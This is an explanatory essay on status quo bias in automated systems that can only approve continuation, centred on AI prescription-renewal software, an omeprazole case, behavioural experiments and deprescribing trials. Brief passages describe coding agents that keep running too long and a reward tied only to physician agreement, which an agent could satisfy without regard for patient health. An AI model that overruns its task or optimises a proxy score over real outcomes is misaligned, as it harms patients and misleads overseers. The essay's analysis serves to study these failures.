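# Status quo bias in automated systems that only decide whether to continue

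## What a continuation-only system decides

Many arrangements run for a fixed term and lapse unless someone extends them. A prescription covers a set number of days, and enrolment in public health insurance has an end date. Organisations have begun to let automated systems handle these extensions, often with less authority than a person doing the same job would have. A *continuation-only system* may extend an arrangement, but it must pass the case to someone else if the arrangement ought to change or end.

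People impose the restriction out of caution, because extending something that a doctor or caseworker has already approved seems a smaller step than starting or ending it. But some of these arrangements should end, and a system that can complete only decisions to extend may let them continue. The problem is clearest in medicine, where a drug that once helped a patient can later do her more harm than good while each renewal looks routine on its own.

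### The choices at a renewal

A *renewal* is a new authorisation for a medicine that the patient already takes. Americans tend to use "refill" both for this and for a further supply under an authorisation that has not run out, but only a renewal requires anyone to decide again. According to *RxRenewal*, a technical guide from Surescripts, whose network carries electronic prescriptions between US prescribers and pharmacies, a pharmacy needs no message from the prescriber while approved refills remain.

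A clinician reviewing a renewal request has five options. She can continue the medicine unchanged, adjust the dose or switch drugs, taper the medicine, stop it, or postpone the decision to gather more information, for instance by ordering a blood test. Tapering means lowering the dose in steps, which helps avoid the symptoms some drugs cause when a patient stops them suddenly. Nilesh Desai, chief pharmacy officer at the University of Miami's medical school, called the renewal "an important clinical checkpoint" in Pharmacy Times' *AI Prescription Refills Spark Debate Over Safety, Oversight, and the Future* (2026). Since the last renewal, the patient's kidneys may have weakened, or another doctor may have added a drug that interacts with the one being renewed.

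The prescriber's possible replies on the Surescripts network roughly follow these courses. The right-hand column gives what remains for a continuation-only system.

| Clinical choice | Prescriber's reply to the pharmacy | Continuation-only system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continue | Approved, or "approved with changes" if only the number of refills differs | Approve |
| Adjust | Replace | Escalate |
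| Taper | Replace, with a lower dose (no separate reply exists) | Escalate |
| Stop | Denied, with a reason | Escalate |
| Gather more information | Pending | Put its set questions to the patient, then approve or escalate |

A denial is a crude way to stop a medicine because it cuts off the supply without telling the patient how to come off the drug. A prescriber may also send one for another reason, such as wanting to see the patient first.

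Surescripts also forbids software from replying to a renewal request before the prescriber can review it. The few exceptions are all denials, such as when the patient has died or the original prescription ruled out renewal requests. Software acting alone on this network is therefore allowed to deny some renewals but never to approve one, which is the reverse of the continuation-only arrangement.

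Utah's pilot of Doctronic's AI chatbot follows the right-hand column. Under the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the software sends the pharmacy any renewal it finds appropriate. During an opening phase, a physician checks each one first. Cases that fall outside the guidelines, look complicated or raise a safety concern go to a licensed physician. The software may not start a new prescription or modify a treatment plan.

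*Escalation* means handing a case to a human instead of deciding it. If no human then acts, the result depends on the *default*, the outcome when nobody makes an active choice. A self-renewing magazine subscription continues by default, while a prescription stops by default because the tablets run out. If no physician picks up an escalated request, the treatment therefore stops without anyone having planned it, and the patient may not have been warned. When the system approves a request, the medicine continues although no clinician has chosen it again. The prescription still expires by law, but for a patient who keeps asking, continuing has become what happens when no clinician thinks about it.

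Human prescribers do not always use their full range of choices either. The same Utah office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes ordinary primary care in which a covering clinician approves a queue of requests with little individual review, though it acknowledges that precise national figures are scarce. A fair comparison would measure the software against that clinician as well as an attentive one.

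### A patient on omeprazole

Take an 82-year-old woman who was in intensive care two years ago with an infection that sent her into shock. Her doctors gave her omeprazole, a proton pump inhibitor (a type of drug that reduces stomach acid), to prevent stress ulcers. In critically ill people, the blood supply to the stomach lining can fail, and the lining may bleed. She recovered and went home with omeprazole on her medication list, and nobody took it off. She now asks for another 90-day supply.

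The original reason for the drug is gone. *Recommendations for Stress Ulcer Prophylaxis in Critically Ill Adults* (Amer, Alhazzani and colleagues, 2026) suggests preventive treatment for patients in shock and suggests stopping it once the risk factors for bleeding have resolved. This shows that her doctors started the omeprazole for a temporary risk, but it doesn't settle what to do for someone two years later, because the advice on stopping is conditional, has very low certainty, and was written for patients in intensive care.

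Patients like her are common. *Medication-related problems in critical care survivors*, a systematic review, covers three studies that followed patients beyond hospital discharge. In one, 58.2% of those with a prescription for stomach protection at three months had it inappropriately. In another, only 5% of patients on such drugs had a compelling reason to continue when telephoned four weeks after discharge. In the latest, the share still taking a proton pump inhibitor without any medical reason was 64%. Estimates of inappropriate prescribing at discharge vary far more, from 15.7% at one US centre to every prescription in three other studies, so the percentages are better read together than singly.

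A system that checks her request against a pharmacy record will find a drug dispensed on time, at a steady dose, for two years, but it won't find the note from intensive care, which is kept elsewhere. The Utah memorandum contrasts the pharmacy's fill record with a full medical record, where a discharge summary may indicate that a doctor stopped or changed a drug whose prescription remains "nominally active in dispensing data". Her summary might contain no such instruction, but it would at least explain why she started the drug. The software can ask her what the medicine is for, and the Doctronic protocol includes a step to establish this. If she answers that it is for her stomach, that is true but doesn't help much, because omeprazole is on the pilot's list of eligible drugs for both acid reflux and peptic ulcer, and her answer could mean either.

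Perhaps she should keep taking it. If she has since had a bleeding ulcer, or takes aspirin every day, a clinician might well want to protect her stomach. *Deprescribing* is the planned reduction or stopping of a medicine whose likely harm now outweighs its benefit. It involves checking for reasons like these and, if there are none, lowering the dose under supervision.

### Missed stops and wrong stops

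| | Continuing was right | Stopping or changing was right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The medicine continued | Correct continuation: she takes daily aspirin and keeps her omeprazole | Missed stop: she has no remaining reason for omeprazole and gets 90 more days |
| The medicine stopped or changed | Wrong stop: she takes daily aspirin and loses her omeprazole | Correct stop: a clinician brings the dose down and watches for symptoms |

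A *missed stop* is a case that continued when it should have stopped or changed. A *wrong stop* is a case that stopped when it should have continued, or one that was right to stop but did so unsafely, such as when a drug that needed tapering was ended abruptly. The review of intensive care survivors found both kinds of error with the same class of drug. In three studies, up to 15.4% of patients went home without the stomach protection they had been taking before they fell ill, because nobody had restarted it.

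The table has no cell for escalation, because an escalated case falls into a cell only after a human has dealt with it. A missed stop can therefore occur either because the system approves the renewal itself or because it escalates the request and the physician approves it. A continuation-only system cannot order a wrong stop, but it can cause one by escalating a sound request that nobody answers before the tablets run out. Scoring only the system's approvals will reveal some of the missed stops and none of the wrong stops.

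### Agent, policy and reward

People who build such systems often describe them in terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trying actions and receiving scores. The *agent* is whatever takes the actions. Its *policy* is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. In a modern system, this rule is stored in the weights of a neural network, so nobody can simply read it. The *reward* is the score, and training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more of it.

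For a renewal system, the observations would be the patient's answers and her pharmacy record, and the actions would be to approve or to escalate. The reward might be one point whenever a reviewing physician agrees with the decision, so her health would affect the score only to the extent that the physician notices it. Because "stop" is not one of the actions, the agent could not learn to stop under any reward. At most, it could learn to escalate the cases in which a clinician would stop. A penalty for stopping would be less restrictive, since the agent could still stop when the case for it was strong enough.

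### The same structure outside medicine

The closest match is in Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes. States must check periodically that each member still qualifies, and they must first try to do so from data they already hold, without contacting the member. Officials call this an *ex parte* renewal. CMS, the federal agency in charge, reminds states in *Basic Requirements for Conducting Ex Parte Renewals of Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility* (2024) that in this process they "may only renew eligibility". A state must contact the member and let her supply new information before it uses what it finds to end coverage, cut benefits or raise premiums. If the data do not support a renewal, she gets a form to fill in.

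In one of the agency's worked examples, Henry qualifies through a disability and may hold no more than $2,000 in countable assets. The state's electronic check finds $350 in savings. The state assumes, without checking again, that his second car is still worth the $1,600 it established when he applied. The total is $1,950, so the state must renew. The assumption is sensible because a second-hand car's value usually falls. A patient's reason for taking a medicine is much less durable, and can disappear within a week of leaving intensive care.

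Medicaid's lopsided rule also has a good justification. CMS wants to keep people who still qualify from losing coverage over paperwork, since gaps in coverage lead to delayed care, interrupted prescriptions and more emergency visits. When stopping wrongly does that much harm, designers may reasonably accept a system that sometimes continues when it should stop.

Until June 2017, the risk-assessment software used by US Immigration and Customs Enforcement could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor. After that, it could recommend only detention or referral. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared decisions just before and just after the change and found that releases fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. Officers overrode the software's detention recommendations only slightly more often than before, and supervisors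 became more likely to overrule them when they did.

The comparison with renewals is loose. The software only made recommendations, and officers could still order release. The agency also changed the tool at the same time to refer two-thirds fewer cases to supervisors, and Hausman could not separate the effect of the new recommendations from that of changes to the flight-risk scores. The halving can therefore be attributed only to the redesign as a whole. Still, officers chose release much less often once the software stopped recommending it, though they remained free to do so. A physician who receives escalated renewals is also free to choose options that the software cannot.

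Software agents face the decision to continue many times in one task. An agent here is a language model running in a loop: it takes an action, such as editing a file, reads the result and repeats until something ends the loop. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, examined how 17 widely used agent frameworks end it. In 13 of them, the model's own output ends the loop, often because the model gives a reply that calls for no further action. Many frameworks also cap the number of steps, which prevents an endless run but doesn't show that the work is finished. The company Cursor used a separate judge agent for a project in which hundreds of coding agents worked for weeks. Lin writes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the judge determined at the end of each cycle whether to continue. The company says that agents still "occasionally run for far too long".

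Both errors in the table have counterparts in automated agents. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines a "termination miss", in which an agent keeps working after giving its final answer, and a "premature termination", in which it quits before meeting the required end conditions. A missed stop is broader than a termination miss because it also includes carrying on with a hopeless task. The controller in *Good Judgment, Bad Advice* (2026) allows for hopeless tasks, since at each decision point it chooses whether the agent should continue, investigate, recover from a failing approach or abandon the task. These options are close to the clinician's choices at a renewal.

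### Accepting a stop and recognising one

Most of these software agents can end their own work, so they are not continuation-only systems. They are useful for comparison because they show how well a model judges when to stop if it has that option.

Recognising that a course of action should end is easily confused with corrigibility, a better-known concern in AI safety. Researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it accepts correction and shutdown from the people responsible for it. Corrigibility concerns how the agent responds to someone else's decision, whereas recognising that a course should end requires the agent to decide from the facts of the case, before anyone has intervened. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) treats whether the agent has already done enough as a control question in its own right, alongside the choice of the next action. Continuing for too long wastes effort and can compound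 risk, while stopping too early presents an unsupported intermediate result as a final answer.

An agent can accept shutdown readily but judge poorly when its task is complete, or the reverse. A renewal system may stop and resume whenever its operator tells it to, yet between those instructions keep approving omeprazole every 90 days for a woman who no longer needs it. The operator has no reason to shut it down, because nothing in the series of approvals looks wrong.

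## Status quo bias, omission bias and good reasons to carry on

A long run of identical approvals doesn't show that the approver was biased. If the woman on omeprazole also took aspirin every day, all eight approvals could have been good decisions. *Status quo bias* means favouring the present state more than its merits, the costs of switching and the available information justify, so anyone who alleges it needs some idea of how much favour the present state deserves.

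Let G be the expected gain from changing course, given what is known at the time, and C the cost of making the change. An unbiased decision-maker changes course whenever G > C, while one with status quo bias does so only when G > C + b, where b is an extra margin that nothing in the case justifies. Researchers can't observe b directly, so they estimate it by making C close to zero, or by giving the same options to people with different starting points and comparing their choices.

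*Inertia* means staying put for any reason, so it can occur when b is zero. *Loss aversion*, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, is one possible cause of b. *The endowment effect, loss aversion, and status quo bias* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1991) describes an economist whose $10 bottles of wine had risen to $200, and who would neither sell a bottle nor buy another at that price. *Sunk-cost reasoning*, which treats what one has already spent as a reason to go on, is another possible cause. *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988) gives the example of a woman who has prepaid for a concert series and feels she must attend every concert despite other engagements, though she would have stayed away had the tickets been free.

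*Omission bias* is the tendency to judge harm caused by inaction less severely than equal harm caused by action. In most situations it favours the same option as status quo bias, because leaving things as they are usually takes no action. The early experiments on status quo bias therefore could not separate the two effects.

### The first experiments

Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave 486 students, most of them in the first year of an MBA, a questionnaire about imaginary decisions. In one, the student inherits money and chooses among four investments. In the neutral version, the inheritance is cash. In the others, much of it is already in one of the four investments, and students were told that the taxes and commissions on any change are insignificant. In the neutral version, 32% of students chose municipal bonds, compared with 47% when the money was already in them and 21% when it was in something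 else. Some of these groups were small (only 19 students started with the bonds), but the same ordering appeared for 46 of the 66 options across the main questions.

Pooling the answers, Samuelson and Zeckhauser fitted two lines:

- share choosing an option when it is the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83 × its neutral share
- share choosing it when something else is the status quo = 0.83 × its neutral share

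When an option is the status quo, about 59% of people choose it if half would choose it from a neutral list, and about 25% choose it if only 10% would. The advantage is therefore largest for options that few people would otherwise choose, so the bias matters even when the choice isn't close.

Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, registered their plans in advance and repeated four of the questions with 311 and then 316 Americans recruited online. They found the bias in decisions about a road-safety budget, the inherited investments and a choice of college jobs, but little sign of it in the choice of a car's colour. They suggest that participants may have read costs into the other questions. Changing a car's colour only requires telling the dealer, whereas changing jobs may mean moving house and making new friends. If so, some of what looked like bias (b)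 was really cost (C). I doubt that this explains all of it, since the investment question ruled out the obvious costs, but its results were also less consistent than those for the budget.

People deciding through a chatbot show a similar pattern. *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making* (Pilli and Nallur, 2025) asked 756 people three of these questions. When the preceding conversation was simple, the results for two of them matched the earlier findings. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) found the bias again in a study of 1,648 people, and a mentally demanding conversation beforehand strengthened it in some of the tasks.

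Repeating a choice is much weaker evidence than these comparisons. Samuelson and Zeckhauser also asked students to lease aircraft for an airline in two successive years, with no cost to switching. When there were two fleets to choose from, 79% of one group and 86% of another kept their first choice, but some of them might have wanted that fleet whatever the economic forecast. It is better to compare students who saw a good forecast in the first year with students who saw it after a bad year. The large fleet was chosen by 64% of the first group and 57% of the second, a difference that could easily be chance. In a version with more fleets in the second year, the figures were 87% and 66%, which is hard to attribute to chance. In another version, the difference was slightly in the opposite direction.

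Real choices are even harder to interpret. Only about 3% of Harvard employees changed their health plan in a typical year. In every age group that Samuelson and Zeckhauser compared, employees who had enrolled before 1980 were two to four times as likely as recent enrollees to be in the long-established Blue Cross plan. This fits status quo bias, but a long-standing member may also have had a doctor she would lose by switching. When Blue Cross introduced a cheaper plan that kept the free choice of doctor, 466 members moved to it within a year, so they were evidently willing to switch when they had little to lose and the change was easy to understand.

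### When keeping things the same takes an action

Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron separated status quo bias from omission bias in 1992 by writing scenarios in which change would happen unless someone prevented it. The table shows their results, as summarised in *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994).

| What the options required | What people preferred |
| --- | --- |
| Action to change, none to keep | Keeping the status quo |
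| Action to keep, none to change | Letting the change happen |
| Action either way | Neither |
| Both options brought something new, and only one required action | The option without action |

On this evidence, the apparent attachment to the status quo was largely reluctance to act. But Baron and Ritov also report that Schweitzer found a preference for the status quo when doing nothing was not an option. In their own 1994 experiments, they found some status quo bias independent of omission bias. Both biases probably exist, and the usual experiment measures their combined effect.

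The reluctance to act can be strong. In an earlier experiment by Ritov and Baron, people imagined that flu would kill 10 in 10,000 children and that a vaccine would prevent it but sometimes kill. Most would not vaccinate their own child unless the vaccine's risk was well below the disease's, and the highest risk they would accept averaged about 5 in 10,000. Regret may be part of the reason. When Baron and Ritov asked 62 students to compare two investors who ended up with the same disappointing result, 42 thought that the one who had kept his shares would feel better than the one who had switched.

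These biases can favour opposite decisions about a prescription. Status quo bias favours renewing the omeprazole, while omission bias favours letting it lapse, because the tablets run out if nobody acts. But once the pharmacy has sent a request, approving and refusing it are both actions, and the only omission is to leave it unanswered. That resembles the third row of the table, where Ritov and Baron found no preference and Schweitzer found one. So these experiments don't settle which bias, if either, makes clinicians reluctant to stop medicines.

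When approval is automatic, the doctor continues by doing nothing, so omission bias and status quo bias both favour continuing.

### How much defaults matter

A default is not always the status quo. When a firm enrols a new employee in a pension unless she objects, enrolment is the default, but she has no existing pension to keep. Researchers have sometimes conflated the two. In a peer review published with Chambers (2023), *Understanding the impact of status quo bias and the default effect*, Julia Nolte describes a planned replication of a well-known default study. The replicators argued that the original had actually measured status quo bias, because the light bulbs that participants could keep or replace were already installed.

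In *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) pooled 58 comparisons of opt-out and opt-in arrangements, covering 73,675 people. Making an option the default raised its uptake by an average of 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). For yes-or-no choices, the increase was about 27 percentage points.

Effects varied widely around the average. Of the 58 comparisons, 46 showed a clear increase, ten showed no clear effect and two showed a decrease. Effects were larger for consumer choices and smaller for environmental ones. To look for causes, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two people rate each study for three possible mechanisms: whether the default looked like a recommendation, whether it seemed to be what the chooser already had, and whether it saved effort. Only the first two predicted larger effects, and most of the variation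 between studies remained unexplained even after adjusting for these factors. The result for effort is weak evidence, because effort hardly varied across the studies. It does vary in real systems. Chile, for example, once replaced a box that people could tick to opt out of organ donation with a notarised statement.

In four experiments, White and colleagues (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, found that a default had a larger advantage when people had to decide quickly and little or none when they had more time. That makes a default more worrying in a queue of renewal requests than in an unhurried consultation, although the experiments did not test prescription renewals.

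Published averages may be too high if studies that find no effect go unpublished. Maier and colleagues (2022) later found this problem in a large collection of studies on nudges, which are small changes to how people encounter a choice. Correcting for publication bias cut the average effect from 0.43 to 0.04 standard deviations. This result doesn't carry over directly to defaults, which are only one kind of nudge. Laurens van Gestel, another of the reviewers published with Chambers, notes that other critics of the nudge literature made an exception for defaults, but would not be surprised to find publication bias there too. Jachimowicz and colleagues had checked their own collection and found that, if anything, studies with large effects were missing. Adjusting for these raised their estimate to 0.80, though they advise caution about this check because the studies differed so much. I would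 treat the existence of default effects as well established, but the 27 points as a poor forecast for any particular system.

### When carrying on is reasonable

Changing course often causes some trouble, and a decision-maker who takes that into account isn't biased. For a medicine, C includes the clinician's time, follow-up appointments and any symptoms on coming off the drug. But most of this trouble happens only once, while the benefit of stopping accumulates. Suppose that stopping the omeprazole causes 5 units of trouble and brings 2 units of benefit every 90 days. Someone who considers only the next 90 days will renew, since 2 is less than 5. Over two years the benefit comes to about 16 units, so stopping was clearly better from the start. A series of renewals can therefore be a mistake without any bias in the usual sense, because each decision covers too short a period.

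An earlier choice also carries information. Samuelson and Zeckhauser note that when analysis takes a lot of effort, it can be sensible to do it once and keep to the result unless the relevant circumstances change. Even someone who has forgotten the original reasons can fairly assume that there were some. A pharmacist or a program checking a specialist's prescription is in roughly this position, and second-guessing the prescription would often be a mistake.

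The strength of this argument depends on how the earlier choice was made. In a 1986 survey of American academics saving for retirement, which Samuelson and Zeckhauser report, only one in three thought their original split between bonds and shares had been an informed choice, and one in four called it a guess. Very few could give a particular reason for having left it unchanged. Repeated renewals may also add little evidence. If each approval after the first was based only on the one before, eight approvals provide about as much evidence as the first alone. In the omeprazole case, the first decision was well informed, but it concerned treatment in intensive care.

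Waiting can also have value. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the patient no longer needs omeprazole, in which case stopping would bring 10 units of benefit, and a 30% chance that she still does, in which case stopping would do 30 units of harm. Stopping today has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2, so it is worse than continuing. Now suppose that her hospital notes will arrive in two weeks and show whether she still needs the drug, and that if she doesn't, the delay reduces the benefit of stopping by 1 unit. Waiting for the notes and then deciding has an expected value of 0.7 × 9 = 6.3, which is better than either stopping now or continuing indefinitely.

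The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that waiting is a good reason to continue only if someone requests the notes, reads them and can act on them. If nobody learns anything during a 90-day renewal, it has the drawbacks of waiting without the benefit.

### The reversal test

*The Reversal Test* (2006), by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, proposes a way to look for status quo bias without an experiment. It applies to quantities that could go up or down, and its main example is human intelligence. If someone thinks that raising intelligence by medical means would have bad consequences overall, Bostrom and Ord ask whether lowering it would be good. If she thinks that would be bad too, she is committed to the view that the present level is better than slightly higher or lower levels. This might be true, but it would be a surprising coincidence unless something had put the level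 there. If she can't explain why the present level is better, there is reason to suspect bias.

Bostrom and Ord allow several kinds of reason for keeping a quantity at its current level. Evolution may have tuned it, the transition may be expensive, the risks may be too great, or the change may wrong people who already exist. To probe the reasons based on cost and risk, they add a *double reversal test*. In their example, a chemical in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and a treatment can exactly offset it. Most people would favour the treatment. Years later the chemical disappears but the treatment keeps working, so intelligence will rise above its original level unless people intervene to lower it. Someone who would let it rise seems to accept the higher level, which Bostrom and Ord take as a strong initial case for having raised it in the first place.

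In the double test, as in Ritov and Baron's scenarios, preserving the status quo takes an action. A person might therefore let intelligence rise because she dislikes intervening, even if she doesn't think the higher level is better. Her answer could then reflect omission bias, so it isn't clear evidence that her earlier objection came from status quo bias.

Some philosophers also reject the assumption that favouring what exists is a mistake. G. A. Cohen and, later, Jacob Nebel defended a preference for keeping an existing valuable thing even when a somewhat better replacement is available. Their view is plausible for an old building or a friendship, but I can't see how it applies to a stomach tablet, which nobody values for its own sake.

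A more serious objection for medicine is that people can be right without being able to explain why. The reason for a prescription may be in a record that the person answering has never seen. Bostrom and Ord claim only that their test shifts the burden of explanation, so if the person fails it, someone should look for the missing record before doing anything else.

The test also works badly where someone has already adjusted the quantity carefully. If a doctor has spent months matching a dose to a patient's blood pressure, both a higher and a lower dose may well be worse, and the months of adjustment explain why. Omeprazole also poses a yes-or-no choice, which can't be tested by varying the dose. The nearest equivalent is to imagine that the patient isn't taking it and ask whether a clinician would start it today. If she wouldn't, the case for continuing has to rest on the drawbacks of stopping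 or the chance that there is an unknown reason to continue, and someone can then check whether these are large enough to justify it.

### Can a system with no stop action be biased?

If a system has no way to stop a medicine, its record of stopping none is no evidence about its judgement. But a continuation-only system still chooses between approving and escalating, and that choice could be biased.

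A *biased judgement* depends on which option is already in place, even though the relevant facts are the same. To detect one, a tester could describe the same patient twice, once as already taking omeprazole and once as a candidate for starting it, and compare the system's estimates of whether she should take it. Researchers have begun to test language models with paired questions like these. If the first description says that she has taken omeprazole for two years without side effects, that is evidence about the drug, so the second would have to include it too, perhaps by saying that she took it for two years without side effects and that her supply ran out last week.

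A *biased arrangement* favours continuing even when the system's judgement is accurate. Let p be the probability that the medicine should stop or change, H the harm of missing this and E the burden of having a human look. If a human would always catch the problem, the system should escalate when p × H > E. With p = 0.2, H = 10 and E = 1, it should escalate, since 2 is greater than 1. If the operator penalises each escalation as though E were 3, the system will approve, even though its estimate of p is still accurate. The arrangement also includes what happens after escalation, which does little good if the physician who receives the case approves everything in the queue.

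How a system presents a choice can also affect people who keep their full authority. Samuelson and Zeckhauser always spelled out the alternatives to the status quo in their experimental questionnaire. They point out that in ordinary life a person may not notice there is a decision to make, which makes the status quo even more likely to prevail. A doctor who sees a list of completed renewals may also not notice that there is a decision to make.

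A system can favour continuing without being biased. Medicaid's renew-only check, for example, protects people who still qualify. The definition at the start of this section suggests that an arrangement is biased if it favours continuing more than the harms of wrongly continuing and wrongly stopping justify. By this standard, a continuation-only rule can be sound for one drug and biased for another.

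The remedy depends on the source of the bias. If the system's estimates of p are accurate, retraining it will help little, and the operator needs to change the penalties, the available actions or what happens after escalation. If it underestimates p for medicines that patients already take, it would still fail to stop many that should be stopped, even if it were given the power to do so, because its estimates would be too low to trigger a stop.

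## How medicines are stopped, and what trials of stopping show

Estimating p, the probability that a medicine should be stopped or changed, requires a way to judge when stopping is right. Clinicians have developed a procedure for this, and researchers have tested versions of it in more than a hundred randomised trials. The procedure takes much longer than approving a renewal and uses information that a pharmacy record doesn't contain.

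### The procedure

The clinician starts by listing everything the patient takes, including medicines bought without a prescription, and finds the reason for each. She then weighs each medicine's likely benefit to this patient against its likely harm. The balance can change with age even if the disease stays the same. A drug that prevents a few heart attacks over ten years offers little to someone with a year to live, while the dizziness it causes starts at once.

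If several medicines look doubtful, the clinician usually first stops the one with the most harm and least benefit, though the patient may care more about getting rid of a different one. Stopping them one at a time makes it easier to tell which change caused a new symptom. Some drugs can be stopped in a day, but others have to be tapered. *Interventions to Address Potentially Inappropriate Prescribing for Older Primary Care Patients* (Persaud, Workentin and colleagues, 2025) names sedatives, opioids and proton pump inhibitors among those known to cause withdrawal symptoms. Afterwards the clinician checks on the patient and restarts the medicine, perhaps at a lower dose, if the original problem returns.

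*Optimizing Therapy to Prevent Avoidable Hospital Admissions in Multimorbid Older Adults (OPERAM)* (Blum, Sallevelt and colleagues, 2021) describes a thorough medication review for hospital patients in four European countries. A doctor and a pharmacist took a structured history of each patient's medicines and entered it into a program, along with diagnoses and laboratory results. The program flagged possible problems. The pair then discussed changes with the hospital doctor and the patient, and wrote to the patient's GP about anything left to do. The process took an average of 97 minutes per patient. A covering clinician with a queue of renewal requests can't spend nearly that long on each one.

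### The Beers and STOPP criteria

Published lists help clinicians decide which medicines to question. The *Beers criteria*, from the American Geriatrics Society, list drugs that older people should generally avoid or limit. The *STOPP criteria* (Screening Tool of Older Persons' Prescriptions) also list such drugs, often for a particular circumstance, such as a sedative in someone prone to falls. A companion list, START, covers treatments that a patient ought to have but doesn't. Researchers call a drug that meets one of the stopping criteria "potentially inappropriate" because a match is a reason to review the drug, and the clinician may well decide to keep it.

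Some criteria require only the patient's age and drug list, but others require more information. One criterion is to avoid statins for preventing a first heart attack or stroke in people aged 85 or over who have established frailty and probably less than three years to live. A program can read the age from a record, but few records have a field for frailty or life expectancy.

Before testing a language model, Socrates, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Deprescribing Opportunities With Large Language Models in Older Adults*, asked six physicians and a pharmacist to score 180 criteria from Beers, STOPP and a shorter list for emergency departments. The panel scored each criterion for clinical risk and for how easily a computer could apply it using a hospital's electronic records. The researchers kept the best 81. These included 62.5% of the Beers criteria but only 45.9% of the STOPP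 criteria, mainly because panel members thought the records wouldn't readily supply the information needed to apply the STOPP criteria. The study took place in a large academic hospital with full notes, and a system that sees only pharmacy data and a patient's answers could apply fewer criteria.

### The omeprazole decision

The Beers criteria advise against regular use of a proton pump inhibitor for more than eight weeks unless the patient has a continuing reason, such as a high risk of bleeding. The 82-year-old woman has taken omeprazole for two years, so her dispensing record is enough to flag her, but it can't show whether she has a continuing reason to take it.

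A clinician can use the algorithm for acid-suppressing drugs from deprescribing.org, a Canadian website. It starts from why the patient is taking the drug. *RxReduce* (Michaels, Evans and colleagues, 2026) groups the algorithm's recommendations as continue, deprescribe (here meaning reduce) and stop. The table gives an example of each.

| Why the patient takes the drug | Recommendation |
| --- | --- |
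| Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer, or long-term anti-inflammatory painkillers with a risk of bleeding | Continue |
| Acid reflux, after a full course of treatment that has controlled the symptoms | Lower the dose, or take it only when symptoms return |
| Prevention of stress ulcers during a stay in intensive care that is now over | Stop |

She says the omeprazole is for her stomach, which fits every row. The clinician requests the hospital's discharge summary, which shows that she started the drug in intensive care. This points to the bottom row, unless something in the top row has become true since. So the clinician asks whether she has ever had a bleeding ulcer, whether anyone has looked at her gullet with a camera, and whether she takes aspirin or ibuprofen, which she could be buying at a supermarket.

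If the answer to each question is no, the recommendation is to stop. After two years of daily use, stopping suddenly can make the stomach produce extra acid for a while, so the clinician may lower the dose first. She warns the patient about heartburn, suggests an antacid for it, and follows up after four and twelve weeks.

The extra acid makes the follow-up harder to interpret. Heartburn two weeks after the last tablet could mean that the patient needs omeprazole, or only that her stomach is still making extra acid. If the clinician restarts the drug at the first complaint, stopping will look like a mistake in the record. Counting restarts will therefore overstate the number of wrong stops.

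If the patient takes aspirin every day, the clinician will probably continue the omeprazole and should write down the new reason for whoever receives the next renewal request. If the discharge summary never arrives and the patient can't remember being given the drug, the clinician has to rely on the other questions and might then try a lower dose under supervision, since that is easy to reverse.

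### Why clinicians continue medicines they might stop

Michaels and colleagues note that a medication review often means scanning hundreds of pages of clinical notes, because the reasons for the prescriptions are scattered through the patient's chart. Persaud and colleagues list lack of time among the known barriers to deprescribing, along with poor sharing of information between prescribers and guidelines that each deal with one disease. A patient with five diseases may take drugs recommended by five guidelines, none of which covers the combination.

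Doctors are also reluctant to stop a drug that a colleague prescribed. A GP may assume that the cardiologist is monitoring a heart drug, while the cardiologist assumes that the GP reviews all the patient's medicines. Lauffenburger (2026), in *Impact of behavioral science-based electronic health record tools on deprescribing*, calls this diffusion of responsibility. These assumptions can last for years, because each doctor takes the other's renewals as a sign that someone has reviewed the drug.

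Fear of blame adds to the reluctance. In 2014, Kristen Anderson and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of prescribers and found that worry about the consequences of stopping was one reason they continued unsuitable drugs. If a doctor stops a blood thinner and the patient has a stroke the next month, people will connect the two. If she continues it and the patient bleeds, they are more likely to see a known side effect of an accepted treatment. This resembles omission bias, but the bias may belong to the people who would judge the doctor, and she may be predicting their reaction quite accurately.

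Patients may not know that they could stop a drug, or may be afraid to stop one that a doctor once recommended. *Deprescribing*, an overview from 2026, adds that patients and doctors both worry about damaging their relationship. Yet patients generally prefer to take fewer medicines. In surveys that Persaud and colleagues cite, some said they would give up 12 weeks of life to avoid taking one pill a day. A doctor who continues a drug because she assumes the patient wants it could easily be wrong. Asking the patient takes less time than most of the procedure.

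Lauffenburger also lists a "tendency to maintain status quo" as a barrier. There is little evidence that it is a separate cause, because asking clinicians what holds them back can't distinguish an unjustified preference for continuing (b) from real burdens such as time and awkward conversations (C). The difference affects what automation could fix. Software could save clinicians time, but it can't account for a reason for treatment that is missing from the records it can access.

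### Does prompting lead to stopping?

The EMPOWER trial in Montreal sent its prompt to patients taking benzodiazepines, sedatives such as lorazepam that increase the risk of falls. *Use of the EMPOWER brochure to deprescribe sedative-hypnotic drugs in older adults* (Martin and Tannenbaum, 2017) reports that the trial recruited 303 long-term users aged 65 to 95 through community pharmacies, and that 261 completed it. The researchers randomised whole pharmacies, as planned in *An educational intervention to reduce the use of potentially inappropriate medications* (Martin, Tamblyn and colleagues, 2013). One group received a brochure about the drug's risks and how to taper it, and the other received the brochure only after the trial.

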